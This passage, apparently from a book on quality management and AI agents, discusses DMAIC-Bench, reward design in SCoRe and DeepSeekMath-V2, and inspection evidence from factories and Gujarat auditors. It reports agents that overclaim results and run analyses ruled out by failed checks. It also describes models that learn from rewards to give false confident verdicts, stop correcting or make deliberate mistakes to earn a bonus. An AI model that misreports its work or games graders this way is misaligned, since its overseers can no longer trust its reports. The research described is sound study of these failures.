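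An agent's ability to run a check is separate from whether the result changes its next step. In *DMAIC-Bench*, Peng, Cheng and colleagues (2026) used quality-management projects to test the latter, which they call self-restraint.

The projects follow DMAIC (Define, Measure, Analyse, Improve, Control), the steps of Lean Six Sigma, a widely used improvement method. Later steps depend on earlier ones. Analysts should not interpret measurements until a study has shown that the instrument or the inspectors are reliable. They should not calculate a process's capability, meaning how well its output fits within the customer's limits, until a control chart has shown that the process is stable.

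The benchmark has 97 tasks based on 15 industrial cases, eight of which follow the course of real improvement projects. The agent requests batches of data, analyses them, keeps a log of its analyses and writes a report for the plant's quality manager. At certain points, its results so far determine whether it should proceed, divert to a different analysis or stop. Because Peng and colleagues generated the data, they were able to present 40 decision points twice, once with data that met the prerequisite and once with data that failed it. An agent that always proceeds or always stops will therefore get one version of each wrong.

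In one case, inspectors accept or reject circuit boards by eye, and the factory must keep its reject rate at or below 2%. In a first study, the inspectors often disagree with an answer key, so the factory rewrites its criteria and runs a second study. The studies measure agreement with kappa, which is 0 when agreement is no better than chance and 1 when it is perfect. The benchmark requires at least 0.60 from every inspector. In one version of the data, the lowest score in the second study is 0.94, and the agent should go on to the production records. In another version, the lowest score is 0.55, and the agent should stop and recommend replacing the visual check with an instrument.

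All 13 agents calculated the 0.55 correctly and went on to analyse the production records. The task didn't mention the 0.60 threshold, but GPT-6 Astra still concluded correctly that the new criteria "did not establish a reliable measurement system". It then calculated a reject rate of 1.25% from the factory's inspection records. That is below the 2% limit, but the inspectors had got about a fifth of their test judgments wrong, so nobody knows how many bad boards they accepted.

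Across all the matched decisions, the agents were right 92% of the time when they should have proceeded (95% interval 86% to 97%) and 19% of the time when they should have stopped or diverted (8% to 30%). On the decisions where they should have stopped or diverted, the best model was right 25% of the time and the worst 10%.

Agents made many of these errors despite reporting the correct diagnostic value. Where they should have stopped or diverted, they made 548 wrong decisions. They had reported the correct value in 201 of these, and in 174 of those 201 it appeared in the log before the analysis it ruled out. That order doesn't prove that the agent had read the value before continuing, because a single script can calculate both results. Counting right and wrong decisions together, agents reported the correct value in 272 cases where they should have stopped or diverted, and acted on it properly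 in only 71 of them (26%).

Control charts made little difference to what the agents did next. In tasks where a chart showed that the process was unstable, the agents still calculated its capability in 216 of 234 attempts. After a trial had confirmed an improvement, they also ran the analysis meant for a failed trial in 23 of 39 cases. They seem to have been running every available analysis out of habit, rather than simply looking for reasons to move forward.

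### How much harm the extra analyses did

The 19% figure depends on a strict rule that counts a decision as wrong if the agent runs an analysis that a failed check has ruled out, even if the report withholds the result or warns readers not to rely on it. GPT-6 Astra's report on the circuit boards gave such a warning.

To find out how often the reports were wrong, Peng and colleagues had certified quality experts review 60 decisions by 11 of the agents, without seeing the benchmark's scores. From this sample, they estimated that agents' reports relied on invalid evidence at 47% (31% to 61%) of the stop-or-divert decisions that agents reached. In these cases, the agent reported a conclusion or recommended an action that the failed check had ruled out. Agents also claimed too much in their reports at 30% of the decisions where proceeding was right, so some of the problem is general overclaiming.

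The experts judged 50% of the stop-or-divert decisions correct, compared with 75% of the decisions to proceed. The gap is 25 percentage points by their judgment and 73 by the benchmark's rule. Agents do perform worse when a prerequisite fails, but the headline figures overstate how often this misleads the reader.

An invalid result is risky to include in a report, even with a warning. One agent introduced a capability figure with a caution about treating the unstable process as a single process. In the project summary, it repeated the figure as a finding about long-term performance but left out the caution, so anyone who read only the summary would have had no warning that the figure was invalid.

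The instructions may explain some of the failures. In the circuit-board case, the agent was asked whether the reject rate had held steady and how it compared with the requirement, but the failed study made both questions unanswerable. An agent that calculated the figures anyway was partly following its instructions.

It is also unclear how well people would do, since none have attempted the tasks. Human analysts skip prerequisites too. In a private collection of 155 industrial projects, only 16 of 63 studies of measuring instruments applied one of the standard acceptance criteria. The experiment did not include a reflection step, so it can't show whether an agent that criticised its own plan before each analysis would stop more often.

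### Giving agents permission to stop

An agent might continue past a failed prerequisite because it expects an unfinished project to count as a failure. To test this, Peng and colleagues added a paragraph to the instructions stating that a project that ends at a failed prerequisite is complete and that continuing past one earns no credit.

GPT-6 Astra improved from 23% to 79% on decisions to stop or divert, but fell from 82% to 67% on decisions to proceed. These figures cover all 300 decisions, including those without a matched version, which is why the score on decisions to proceed starts below 92%. Claude Fable 5.1 rose from 17% to 44% on decisions to stop or divert and did no worse on decisions to proceed. DeepSeek-V4-Pro stayed at 23%. Of the 13 models, 12 remained below 50% on decisions to stop or divert.

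Whether GPT-6 Astra's change is an improvement depends on how much harm each kind of error does. The agent should stop or divert in 52 of the benchmark's decisions and proceed in the other 248, so the model got about 29 more of the 52 right and about 37 more of the 248 wrong. The permission is worth giving only if wrongly continuing does at least 1.3 times as much harm as an error where the agent should have proceeded. In a factory whose prerequisites rarely fail, the ratio would have to be higher.

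Peng and colleagues repeated the test on 32 paired tasks with the models that had changed most and least. They also tried stating directly that an agent must not run an analysis whose prerequisite has failed, and listing the main prerequisites. In another version, the agent could declare its results to a program that reported whether each prerequisite held.

| Instructions | GPT-6 Astra, right to stop or divert | GPT-6 Astra, right to proceed | DeepSeek-V4-Pro, right to stop or divert | DeepSeek-V4-Pro, right to proceed |
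|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 21% | 81% | 19% | 78% |
| Permission to stop | 70% | 70% | 19% | 79% |
| Stated rule | 33% | 40% | 44% | 77% |
| Stated rule and replies from the program | 47% | 50% | 49% | 81% |

The stated rule helped DeepSeek-V4-Pro with almost no downside, but it halved GPT-6 Astra's accuracy on decisions to proceed. Because the same instruction can affect models differently, anyone adding one should test it on cases where the agent ought to continue as well as on cases where it ought to stop.

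Enforcing the stop from outside works more like the wire on the General Motors welding machine. A program can hold back the next batch of data, or the permission to push code, until the prerequisite has passed. DMAIC-Bench has some locks of this kind, but they open when the agent declares that a check has passed, whether or not it has. They also can't work when the forbidden analysis uses the same data as the check, as with a capability calculation and a control chart. A lock is stronger if the program runs the check itself and controls something the agent needs.

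Results from a further set of 16 genetics tasks suggest that clear instructions may help. The instructions stated each rule and what failing it ruled out, and three OpenAI models made 62 of 72 stop decisions correctly. When the instructions gave the numerical thresholds but not the consequences, correct stops on a first attempt fell from 20 of 24 to 17 of 24. These tasks differed from the industrial ones in subject, instructions and locks, so the comparison doesn't show which difference mattered most.

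### How hospitals use Plan-Do-Study-Act

Plan-Do-Study-Act is a method for the second duty, removing the cause. Hospitals have used it since the 1990s, and two reviews examined how closely published hospital projects followed it.

*Systematic review of the application of the plan–do–study–act method* (Taylor, McNicholas and colleagues, 2014) found 73 articles, 47 of which gave enough detail for a full assessment. Only 14 described a series of cycles that each built on the last. Most of the others reported a single cycle, which amounts to making a change once. Just two of the 14 started with a small test and enlarged it as confidence grew.

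Only four of the 47 articles (9%) stated a prediction, although Deming used "study" to mean comparing results with a prediction. Seven (15%) used measurements taken at least monthly, and none used control charts or other statistical process control on the results. Without these, it's hard to tell an improvement from routine variation.

Deming's complaint about the name "Plan-Do-Check-Act" has some support. Among projects that used his preferred name, 11 of 25 had linked cycles, compared with 3 of 22 that used "check". But the projects using "check" tended to be older, and their age may explain the difference more than the name does.

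*Can quality improvement improve the quality of care?* (Knudsen, Laursen and colleagues, 2019) reviewed 120 projects published in 2015 and 2016, of which 72 were documented well enough for a full assessment. The reviews defined the first two rows of the table similarly, but each had its own list of essential features.

| Feature | Taylor and colleagues | Knudsen and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Cycles that built on one another | 14 of 47 (30%) | 57 of 72 (79%) |
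| Three or more measurements at regular intervals | 15 of 47 (32%) | 48 of 72 (67%) |
| Control charts | 0 of 47 | 24 of 72 (33%) |
| All the features the review considered essential | 2 of 73 (3%) | 3 of 72 (4%) |

Practice had apparently improved, but only 10 of the 72 projects (14%) tried a change on a small scale before introducing it to a whole department.

Almost all of the 120 projects (98%) reported an improvement, but of the 50 that set a numerical target, only 32 reached it (64%). Of the 70 without a target, 68 reported an improvement (97%). A project can hardly fail if it has no target, just as an agent with unlimited retries will eventually pass.

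Neither review shows that following the method closely leads to better care. Taylor and colleagues did not compare adherence with outcomes, and both reviews relied on published reports. Some projects may have run small trials without reporting them, and unsuccessful projects may never have been published. The reviews do show that a project's claim to have used Plan-Do-Study-Act is weak evidence that anyone tested whether a change worked.

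### How rework crowds out prevention

People who know that prevention is better may still never do it. Repenning and Sterman studied this problem in more than a dozen companies and explained it with a model they first developed at a carmaker.

In the model, output depends on how long people work and on the capability of the process, meaning how much good output an hour of work produces. Working longer, or repairing defective products in overtime, raises output at once, but only while people keep doing it. Time spent improving the process raises the output of every later hour, but only after a delay, which may be a few months for a simple machine and several years for product development. Capability also declines if nobody maintains it.

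When output falls short of its target, managers ask for more work. Once people have no more hours to give, they take time from maintenance and improvement. Output rises at first because capability doesn't fall straight away. When capability does fall, output drops below the target again, and people have even less time for improvement. Repenning and Sterman call this the capability trap.

An invented example shows how small the difference between escape and capture can be. Suppose a team has ten hours a week for rework and improvement together, and rework comes first. Each hour of improvement permanently removes 0.2 hours of weekly rework, while wear and tear adds one hour. If *R* is this week's rework in hours, next week's is:

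*R* + 1 − 0.2(10 − *R*) = 1.2*R* − 1

Rework stays the same if it starts at exactly five hours. A team that starts with four hours of rework has 3.8 the next week and none by the ninth. A team that starts with six has 6.2 the next week, and by the ninth week rework fills all ten hours. Both teams are equally skilled and follow the same rule. The second team could reverse this if its manager gave it a few extra hours for improvement early on, but the number of hours it needs grows every week.

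The trap is hard for managers to notice because events can seem to confirm a wrong diagnosis. Repenning and Sterman give the example of managers who think output is low because people are not working hard enough. They demand more, and output rises by the equivalent of six hours per person per week. Workers gain two of those hours by taking shorter breaks and four by abandoning training and improvement. The managers don't see that training and improvement have been abandoned, so they overestimate the effect of their pressure by a factor of three. When capability falls months later, they conclude that people are slacking off again.

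This evidence comes from interviews, company records and simulations, so it is better evidence of how the trap can work than of how common it is. It applies to agents only by analogy. The people who maintain an agent's instructions, tests and tools have limited hours, even though the agent doesn't. If the agent repairs each error easily, they may never see a reason to look for the cause, even though every repair takes time and can break something else.

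### When agents store lessons from their failures

An agent that keeps no memory between sessions will repair the same kind of error again and again. Storing lessons is meant to prevent this. In Reflexion, the 2023 method described earlier, the agent wrote an account of each failure and read it before retrying the task.

In one of Reflexion's experiments, written reflections on failures helped GPT-4 only when it also had tests to run. It solved 60% of 50 hard Rust programming problems without help, 68% with reflections and tests, and 52% with reflections but no tests.

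Each of Reflexion's lessons applied to one task, so a bad lesson could do only limited damage. A lesson that an agent applies to all its later work changes the process, and a wrong diagnosis can last a long time. The long-lived tests that enforced faults in SciPy and other Python projects work like stored lessons, because they fail when a later programmer corrects the fault.

A stored diagnosis can also look right by chance, like the managers' belief about lazy workers. Suppose a test fails 30% of the time because of a slow network. An agent blames a failure on a configuration setting, changes it and reruns the test. The test has a 70% chance of passing even though the change did nothing, and if it passes, the agent may save the new setting as the fix. Ten passes in a row would be better evidence, since a useless change would produce them only about 3% of the time (0.7¹⁰). Restoring the old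 setting to see whether the failures return would be better still.

Atreja, White and colleagues (2026), in *Pioneer Agent*, describe a system that tests each remedy before keeping it. It uses one language model to improve another, smaller model that is already in use:

1. A person or a language model marks the small model's failures.
2. The agent sorts the failures into types and tests the small model with new examples to confirm each suspected weakness.
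3. It assembles training data from corrected failures, similar-looking cases with different answers, and some of the original training examples, which help the model keep what it already knows.
4. It retrains the small model and tests it on the failures and on a separate set of questions that it used to answer correctly.
5. It accepts the new version only if the failures improve and no more than two of the previously correct answers become wrong.

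Atreja and colleagues compared this with simply retraining on the failures, in seven scenarios using artificial records with increasing amounts of misleading data. Their system improved the small model or left it no worse in all seven. Simple retraining lowered performance by up to 43 percentage points. The two approaches differed in several ways, so the comparison does not show how much of the benefit came from the final test.

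Another of their experiments shows why a system needs a way to reject changes. The agent was training a small model from scratch to answer science questions, and by the sixth attempt accuracy had risen from 5.3% to 72.6%. Each of the next five changes made the model worse, and the agent discarded them.

*Pioneer Agent* retrains a model and does not test written notes, so it is indirect evidence about agents that save lessons as text, but the procedure should transfer. Before adding a standing instruction, an agent or its user can test it on the tasks that failed and on a sample of tasks that used to succeed. The second sample has to be fairly large. If a new instruction spoils 2% of the tasks that used to succeed, a sample of 50 has a 64% chance of including at least one spoiled task, and it takes about 150 to raise the chance to 95%. Even a 2% rate matters because a lesson usually concerns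 a rare failure. An instruction that prevents an error in one task in 200 but spoils one in 50 spoils four tasks for every error it prevents, and the agent's notes will mention only the prevented error.

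## Keeping pressure and rewards from deciding the result

Most of the errors described so far passed a check because the checker missed them, but a checker can also notice a failure and record a pass. Quality engineers call this flinching when the measurement fails by a small amount. Suppose a shaft may be at most 10.00 mm wide and the gauge reads 10.01. The inspector writes down 10.00 because they know that the part will almost certainly work and that rejecting it means scrap and an argument.

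### How flinching shows up in the records

Flinching can't be detected from a single reading, but it can show up across many. If the true widths vary smoothly, about as many shafts should measure just above the limit as just below it. Flinching shifts readings from just outside the limit to just inside, so the counts become uneven. Suppose 30 readings lie very close to the limit, 24 inside and six outside. If each were equally likely to fall on either side, the chance of six or fewer falling outside would be less than one in a thousand.

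The heap is a reason to suspect the readings but doesn't prove them wrong, because operators may have measured the shafts themselves and ground down the ones that were slightly too wide. To find out, someone has to measure a sample again without seeing the first readings.

People are most tempted to flinch when a small difference in the number makes a large difference to somebody. *Day 7* (Neave, 2022), part of a course on Deming's ideas, distinguishes numbers that managers use for guidance from numbers they use for judgment, reward or punishment. In the second case, reaching the number becomes the objective. In one example, a furniture shop paid a 10% commission on weekly sales of $7,000 or more and 5% on anything less. If the rate applied to the whole week's sales, a salesperson who sold $7,000 earned about $350 more than one who sold $6,999.99.

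Deming warned in *Some Theory on the Influence of the Inspector and Environmental Conditions* (1972) that people too often treat inspection results as beyond question. A result depends on the inspector as well as the item, the instrument and the test method, so he wanted companies to measure the inspector's influence and reduce it through training.

In *Out of the Crisis*, Deming describes a factory where the final inspection found just under 9% of items defective on average, and the figure never reached 10% on any day. There was a rumour that the manager would close the plant if it did. The inspector was afraid and kept the figure down to protect everyone's jobs, so training would not have helped.

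The average looked normal, but the daily figures varied too little. Suppose the inspector examined 200 items a day and 9% were defective overall. By the formula used earlier for the data-entry clerk, the standard deviation is √(200 × 0.09 × 0.91), or about four items, which puts the control limits at roughly 3% and 15%. By chance, the figure would reach 10% or more on about a third of days, so the probability of 40 days in a row below 10% is less than one in a million. The limits on this kind of chart depend only on the average and the number of items inspected, so the low variation in the false figures couldn't narrow them.

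Deming's eighth point for managers was "Drive out fear". *Deming's Point 8 of 14* (Baudin, 2012) explains that this did not mean hiding real dangers, such as competitors, from employees. In the inspector's factory, the harm came from making everyone's job depend on one day's figure. The manager may have meant the threat to improve quality, but because of it nobody knew the true defect rate.

### The audit experiment in Gujarat

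The inspector's story is a single case, with no comparison to show what the same person would have reported without the threat. *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) provides a comparison from a large field experiment in the Indian state of Gujarat, run with the state's pollution regulator on 473 industrial plants, most of them textile factories. Each plant had to have an outside auditor visit three times a year, measure its air and water pollution, and report to the regulator.

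Under the existing rules, each plant chose and paid its own auditor. The average price was about 24,000 rupees, although Duflo and colleagues estimated that auditing a textile plant properly cost about 40,000. Some auditors were evidently reporting readings they had not taken. The rules already allowed the regulator to disqualify dishonest auditors and barred firms from auditing the same plant for more than three years in a row.

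Duflo and colleagues chose about half of the plants at random and changed the arrangement for them over two years:

1. The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random, and the plant had to accept the choice.
2. A central fund paid the auditor a flat 45,000 rupees, whatever the report said.
3. Staff from engineering colleges made unannounced visits to re-inspect a random 20% of the readings, measuring the same pollutants in the same places, usually within a couple of weeks.
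4. In the second year, the fee depended on how closely the auditor's readings matched the re-inspections. The most accurate half of the auditors received 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000 and the least accurate quarter 35,000.

Near the end, the colleges also re-inspected a sample of the plants that still chose their own auditors. Those auditors had no warning, so the comparison shows how they normally reported. The first two rows of the table cover suspended particulate matter (dust and soot in boiler exhaust).

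| | Plant chose and paid the auditor | New arrangement |
|---|---|---|
| Auditors' dust readings between 75% and 100% of the limit | 73% | 39% |
| Re-inspection readings in the same range | 19% | 14% |
| Readings of all pollutants falsely reported as within the limit | 29% | 5% |

At plants that chose their own auditors, 93% of the auditors' dust readings were within the limit. On re-inspection, 59% were over it.

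The heap of readings just inside the limit did not appear on re-inspection. It would have if plants had cleaned up only as much as the law required, or if the regulator had set the limit at a level most plants already met. Re-inspectors also found that some plants were far cleaner than their auditors had reported. Duflo and colleagues suggest that writing down a narrow pass was cheaper than properly measuring a very low reading. Doing so goes beyond flinching, which starts from a real measurement.

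If the re-inspections were accurate and auditors never reported a clean reading as a violation, these results imply that auditors the plants hired caught about 35% of the violations and auditors under the new arrangement caught about 86%.

Some audit firms worked under both arrangements at once. The same firm was 18 percentage points less likely to report a reading as within the limit when the plant had not hired it, so the difference was not due to the firms' skill.

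Plants also responded to the new arrangement by polluting less. About six months after the last audits, their pollution was 0.21 standard deviations lower on average than that of the other plants. Capping a few extreme readings reduces this estimate to between 0.11 and 0.14. Nearly all of the improvement came from the dirtiest plants, and the share of readings within the limit hardly changed. This fits how the regulator enforced the limit. It threatened closure or cut off a plant's electricity in less than 10% of cases when its own inspectors found a reading just over the limit, but in more than 70% when the reading was over ten times the limit.

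The experiment introduced all the changes together, so it cannot show which mattered most. The pollution levels that auditors reported jumped at the start of the second year, when pay for accuracy began, but did not jump at the other plants. This suggests that pay for accuracy helped, though its timing was not random. Duflo and colleagues also argue that the changes depend on one another. Without re-inspection, for example, auditors could have collected the higher fee even if they reported inaccurately.

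This is indirect evidence about self-inspection, because the auditors were outsiders judging a client's pollution, not their own work. A worker who inspects their own output may have more to lose from a bad result. The random assignment of auditors also can't carry over, because inspection by someone else is no longer self-inspection.

Re-inspecting a random sample can carry over from quality management to language-model agents, and so can pay that doesn't depend on the verdict. Re-inspection has to come with a penalty for false passes. If someone re-inspects one item in five and always recognises a false pass, the penalty for each one caught has to be more than five times what the checker gains from a false pass to make honesty the better choice.

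### What reinforcement learning rewards

A language model's training involves rewards. In reinforcement learning, the model attempts many tasks, and a grader, which can be a person, a program or another model, gives each attempt a score called the reward. Training then adjusts the model so that attempts like the high-scoring ones become more likely.

Suppose that in each attempt a model does some work and then gives a verdict on it, and that 60% of the work is right. How the verdict changes depends on what the grader rewards.

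If the grader sees only the report and rewards good news, a confident verdict earns the full reward whether or not it is true. If the grader examines only the work, the verdict doesn't affect the reward, so training gives the model no reason to make it accurate. If the grader compares the verdict with the true state of the work, a model that always claims success earns the reward the 60% of the time that its work is right. It can do better only by recognizing when its work is wrong.

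Training of the first kind could help explain why the coding agents described at the start often claimed more than they had done or checked. The studies of those agents did not examine their training, so this is only a possibility.

### SCoRe and the models that learned not to correct

An early attempt to train self-correction shows how easily a reward can produce the wrong habit. In *Training Language Models to Self-Correct via Reinforcement Learning*, Kumar, Zhuang and colleagues (2024) had Google's Gemini 1.5 Flash answer mathematics problems, then gave it a standard instruction to correct any error, with no outside information. Before this training, the model's accuracy fell from 52.6% on the first attempt to 41.4% on the second.

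The researchers first tried training the model on examples of correction. One method used cases where the model had successfully corrected itself, and another paired its wrong answers with right ones. They also tried adding examples in which a right answer stayed right. The last two columns of the table give shares of all problems.

| Training examples | First attempt right | Second attempt right | Wrong answers corrected | Right answers spoiled |
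|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 52.6% | 41.4% | 4.6% | 15.8% |
| Successful corrections | 55.4% | 41.2% | 5.4% | 19.6% |
| Successful corrections and unchanged right answers | 53.6% | 54.0% | 2.6% | 2.2% |
| Wrong answers paired with right ones | 52.4% | 54.2% | 5.4% | 3.6% |
| Paired answers and unchanged right answers | 55.0% | 55.0% | 0% | 0% |

The model in the last row changed no right answers to wrong ones because it had stopped making corrections. Kumar and colleagues found that simple reinforcement learning led to much the same result. If the reward depends only on whether the final answer is right, a model can earn it by improving its first answer and then repeating it.

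Training on a fixed collection of errors also made the model better at correcting those errors but worse at correcting the ones it was now making.

The SCoRe method trains a model on its own current mistakes in two stages. The first stage rewards better second attempts while keeping first attempts close to those of the original model, so the model can't earn the reward just by answering better the first time. The second stage rewards both attempts and adds a bonus for improving between them.

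A bonus like this can also, in principle, reward deliberate mistakes. If each right attempt earns one point and a successful correction earns more than one extra, a model scores highest by getting its first answer wrong and then correcting it.

After SCoRe training, the model's second attempts were 4.4 percentage points more accurate than its first, whereas before this training they were 11.2 points less accurate. Most of this change came from the model learning to leave right answers alone or, in Deming's terms, to stop tampering. The share of problems where it spoiled a right answer fell from 15.8% to 1.4%, while the share where it corrected a wrong one rose only from 4.6% to 5.8%.

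### DeepSeekMath-V2 and the checker of the checker

SCoRe rewarded better answers, so it trained the model's judgment only indirectly. Shao, Luo and colleagues (2025), in *DeepSeekMath-V2*, rewarded the judgment itself. Their model writes mathematical proofs, and they trained it in several steps:

1. Mathematicians scored a sample of model-written proofs. A complete and rigorous proof received 1, a sound one with small errors or omissions received 0.5, and a fundamentally flawed one received 0.
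2. Shao and colleagues trained a verifier, a model that lists a proof's faults and then gives it a score. Its reward was 1 minus the difference between its score and the mathematicians' score.
3. This left a loophole, because a verifier could give a bad proof the right low score while inventing the faults. The mathematicians therefore also scored the verifier's criticisms, and Shao and colleagues used those scores to train a second checker, the meta-verifier. It judges whether the faults are real and whether they justify the score.
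4. They multiplied the verifier's reward by the meta-verifier's score, so that invented faults no longer paid.
5. They trained another model to write proofs, using the verifier as its grader.

On proofs set aside for testing, the average quality rating of the verifier's criticisms rose from 0.85 to 0.96, and its scores for the proofs stayed as accurate as before. But the quality ratings came from the meta-verifier, and the verifier had been trained to get high ratings from it, so ratings by mathematicians would be stronger evidence.

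When the proof-writing model had to write a proof and assess it in the same reply, it tended to call the proof correct even where the verifier easily found flaws, as earlier research on self-correction would predict. Rewarding the model only for good proofs does nothing to make these assessments accurate.

Shao and colleagues therefore gave 76% of the reward for the proof and 24% for the assessment. The assessment was rewarded only if its score matched the verifier's and its criticisms were sound. The table shows the total reward for right and wrong proofs, assuming that an accurate score comes with sound criticisms.

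| Proof | The model's verdict | Reward |
|---|---|---|
| Right | Right | 1.00 |
| Right | Wrong | 0.76 |
| Wrong | Wrong | 0.24 |
| Wrong | Right | 0 |

When a model can't find a proof, it now does better to admit it. A correct proof still gets the best result, so the model also has a reason to look for faults and fix them before it answers.

A model that maximises this reward will approve any proof that is more likely right than wrong, so one approval is not enough for a user who needs more certainty. Suppose a proof has a 60% chance of being right and is otherwise fundamentally flawed. The assessment reward averages 0.24 × 0.6, or 0.144, if the model calls the proof right, and only 0.096 if the model calls it wrong.

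In Shao and colleagues' most thorough tests, the model started with 64 proofs of each problem and checked each proof 64 times. It revised the best proofs using the criticisms and repeated this for up to 16 rounds, stopping early if a proof passed all 64 checks. The same model wrote and checked the proofs, and mathematicians graded the best one for each problem. The model solved five of the six problems from the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad and four of the six from the 2024 China Mathematical Olympiad. On the 2024 Putnam competition it scored 118 out of 120, while the best human score was 90.

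These scores reflect heavy computation as well as the training, so they don't show how much better the model had become at judging its own work. Shao and colleagues report more direct evidence. On the problems the model solved, its proofs passed all 64 checks, and on the others it typically identified the real faults in its proofs. But there were only four problems it did not fully solve, out of 24 in these three competitions, and they don't report how often false proofs passed.

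In a smaller test on 31 problems proposed for the 2024 Olympiad, the proofs improved as the model revised them more times, up to eight attempts in all. The proofs the model rated highest were also better than its average proof, although here the verifier did the marking.

The method has one weakness that could grow over time. As the proofs became harder to mark, Shao and colleagues began to score them automatically for training, and in the last two rounds this procedure replaced the mathematicians entirely. A proof received a score of 1 if repeated checks by the verifier found no genuine fault. If every check misses the same error, the faulty proof enters the training data as correct, and the next verifier learns to approve it. Shao and colleagues found that the automatic scores agreed well with experts' judgments, which limits the risk as long as someone keeps comparing the two.

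SCoRe and DeepSeekMath-V2 qualify the 2023 finding by Huang and colleagues that models often made their reasoning worse by revising it. Those models were only prompted to look again and had not been trained to judge their own answers. SCoRe produced a small gain, and DeepSeekMath-V2 suggests that much larger gains are possible for proofs.

However, neither model learned to judge itself without outside help. Kumar and colleagues used known answers during training, and Shao and colleagues started from the mathematicians' scores, so the outside feedback came before the model was in use. Neither study tested whether the habit carries over to work with no agreed standard, such as checking whether a web page now does what its user wanted.

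### Whether the comparison with fear holds

Deming's inspector expected a bad result to have consequences and changed the figures to avoid them. A model doesn't need to expect consequences to behave in a similar way. If confident verdicts earned high rewards in training, it will tend to keep producing them, even when its output isn't being scored. Kumar and colleagues' experiments show how strongly training can shape this kind of behaviour. When they changed only the examples used to train the same starting model, it went from spoiling many right answers to changing nothing at all. Those examples were not rewards, but like rewards, they made some responses more likely than others.

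The comparison is weaker for remedies. In Gujarat, the same audit firm reported more honestly at one plant than at another because its incentives differed there. A model's habits carry over from one job to the next, so removing the pressure during inspection may change nothing if they come from training. The closest counterpart to driving out fear is to correct the training reward before anyone uses the model.

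The instructions can still make some difference, as they did when Peng and colleagues gave agents permission to stop. The prompt for DeepSeekMath-V2 includes the threat "If you cheat, we will know, and you will be penalized!", but the penalty is for calling a wrong solution right, and the prompt allows the model to report faults it couldn't fix. In Deming's factory, by contrast, the rumour was that bad news would be penalized whether or not it was true. Shao and colleagues do not report what happens without these lines in the prompt, so the wording may have contributed to the model's honesty along with the reward.

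Most people who build a checking loop can't retrain the model, but they can re-inspect its work, as the colleges did in Gujarat. Suppose an agent has to write tests that run at least 80% of a program's code, and most of its reports give a figure between 80% and 81%. The agent may have stopped as soon as it reached the target, just as a plant might clean up only as far as the law requires. Measuring test coverage again for a random sample of the programs would show whether the figures are accurate.

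## Letting self-checks replace outside inspection

Re-inspecting a random sample, as the colleges did in Gujarat, takes far less work than having an outsider inspect everything. Sampling lets a company hand most inspection to the people who do the work, as aerospace factories have done for decades. But once the outside inspectors have gone, the defects that a self-check misses may no longer appear in anyone's records.

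### Juran's conditions for self-control

Joseph Juran argued that workers can be responsible for their results only if they are in what he called a state of self-control. Systematic Solutions' *About Self Control* quotes his definition, in which "one person has complete control over achieving the planned results". Juran set three conditions:

1. The worker knows what the result should be.
2. The worker knows what the result actually is.
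3. The worker can adjust the process when the two differ.

The organisation has to provide all three conditions. The worker with the dish of springs has them because each device needs two springs, the dish shows whether one is left, and the worker can install it. The welding operator at General Motors could not see the nuts, and so lacked the second condition until the engineers added the wire. The coding agent in the dropdown case also lacked it, because the build result gave no information about the controls on the page.

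Aerospace standards also set conditions for the process. SAE International's *Aerospace Operator Self-Verification Programs* (2005) recommended self-checks for processes that a company judged "mature". A later European standard, *EN 9162:2018*, applies self-checks to processes that are stable and capable of meeting every requirement.

The company still decides whether its own process qualifies, even though it saves money by needing fewer inspectors. The standard therefore includes independent surveillance, in which someone unaffiliated with those in control observes or audits the self-checks. The International Aerospace Quality Group's *9162 Change Summary Presentation* (2023) proposed an option to suspend a process until it is stable again.

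In European drug-manufacturing rules, "self-inspection" means a company's inspection of its own premises, staff and procedures. The European Commission's *Self Inspection* still requires competent people to inspect "in an independent and detailed way" and to record their findings and the company's response. It also says that audits by outside experts may be useful.

### Operator certification at three aerospace companies

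The most favourable evidence comes from *Operator Certification* (Cowap and Schoonmaker, 1996), a study of three unionised aerospace companies. Certification meant training production workers to inspect their own parts, giving them the tools to do so and authorising them to approve the work.

At Company B, one of the companies in the study, an inspector first audited every part a new operator made. An average operator passed this stage within five working days and reached level 1, where inspectors audited 20% of parts. Operators moved up a level after seven successful audits, and each level had fewer audits than the one before.

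| Certification level | Share of parts audited | Bad parts approved, on average, by the time an audit finds one |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20% | 5 |
| 2 | 10% | 10 |
| 4 | 5% | 20 |
| 6 | 2% | 50 |
| 10 | 0.5% | 200 |

The last column is 1 divided by the audit rate, assuming that the auditor recognises every bad part. It does not depend on how often the operator makes mistakes, although a careless operator reaches the 200th bad part sooner than a careful one.

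Operators took about 13 months to reach level 6 and more than four years to reach level 10. If each audit covered one part, an operator reached level 6 after 35 clean audits. That many clean audits support a claim that at least 92% of the approved parts were good, by the calculation used earlier for seeded defects. This is a modest guarantee for aircraft parts.

In addition to using audits, Company B gave each operator a private code for approving parts, which the shop supervisor couldn't use. An operator under pressure to approve a part could enter an "escape" code instead. The screen looked as if the part had passed, but the system called an inspector to the area. Operators could therefore avoid flinching without openly defying their supervisor.

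If an operator and an inspector disagreed, two supervisors investigated. A quality supervisor could decertify an operator, after which inspectors checked all of that person's work. The company also worked hard to meet Juran's first condition. Engineers rewrote the work instructions and tested them with the operators. An engineer whose instructions were repeatedly unclear could lose the right to issue them without review.

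Between 1986 and 1992, Company B's mechanical inspection staff fell by 44%, and the time to make a part in its shops fell from 12.1 weeks to 7.3. Cases sent to its Material Review Board, which decides what to do with defective parts, fell by about 66%, and by more than 90% for military products.

These figures are encouraging, but they don't isolate the effect of the self-checks. The company improved its instructions and training at the same time. Cowap and Schoonmaker had no comparison group and didn't adjust the board's case counts for the number of parts made. More importantly, a defect reaches the board only if someone reports it, so the number of cases could fall because quality improved or because fewer people were looking for defects.

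The evidence from the other two companies is weaker. Company A had started too recently to have results. Company C's standard time for one operation was 81 minutes with self-inspection and 110 with an inspector, but these are planned times, and nearly all the difference is the 29 minutes allotted to the inspector.

Company B first introduced self-inspection in 1976, everywhere at once, and failed. On its second attempt, the company started with small pilots and better training, and cancelled end-of-line inspections only after their findings agreed with the operators' own.

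### Why a falling flag rate is ambiguous

The drop in Company B's cases is hard to interpret. In the running example, the checker flags 125 of 1,000 items. If that later falls to 85 of 1,000, the checker may have become worse at finding defects, or the work may have improved.

| | Before | Checker gets worse | Work gets better |
|---|---|---|---|
| Defective items | 100 | 100 | 47 |
| Catch rate | 80% | 40% | 80% |
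| False-alarm rate | 5% | 5% | 5% |
| Items flagged | 125 | 85 | 85 |
| Flagged items that are good | 36% | 53% | 56% |
| Passed items that are defective | 2.3% | 6.6% | 1.0% |
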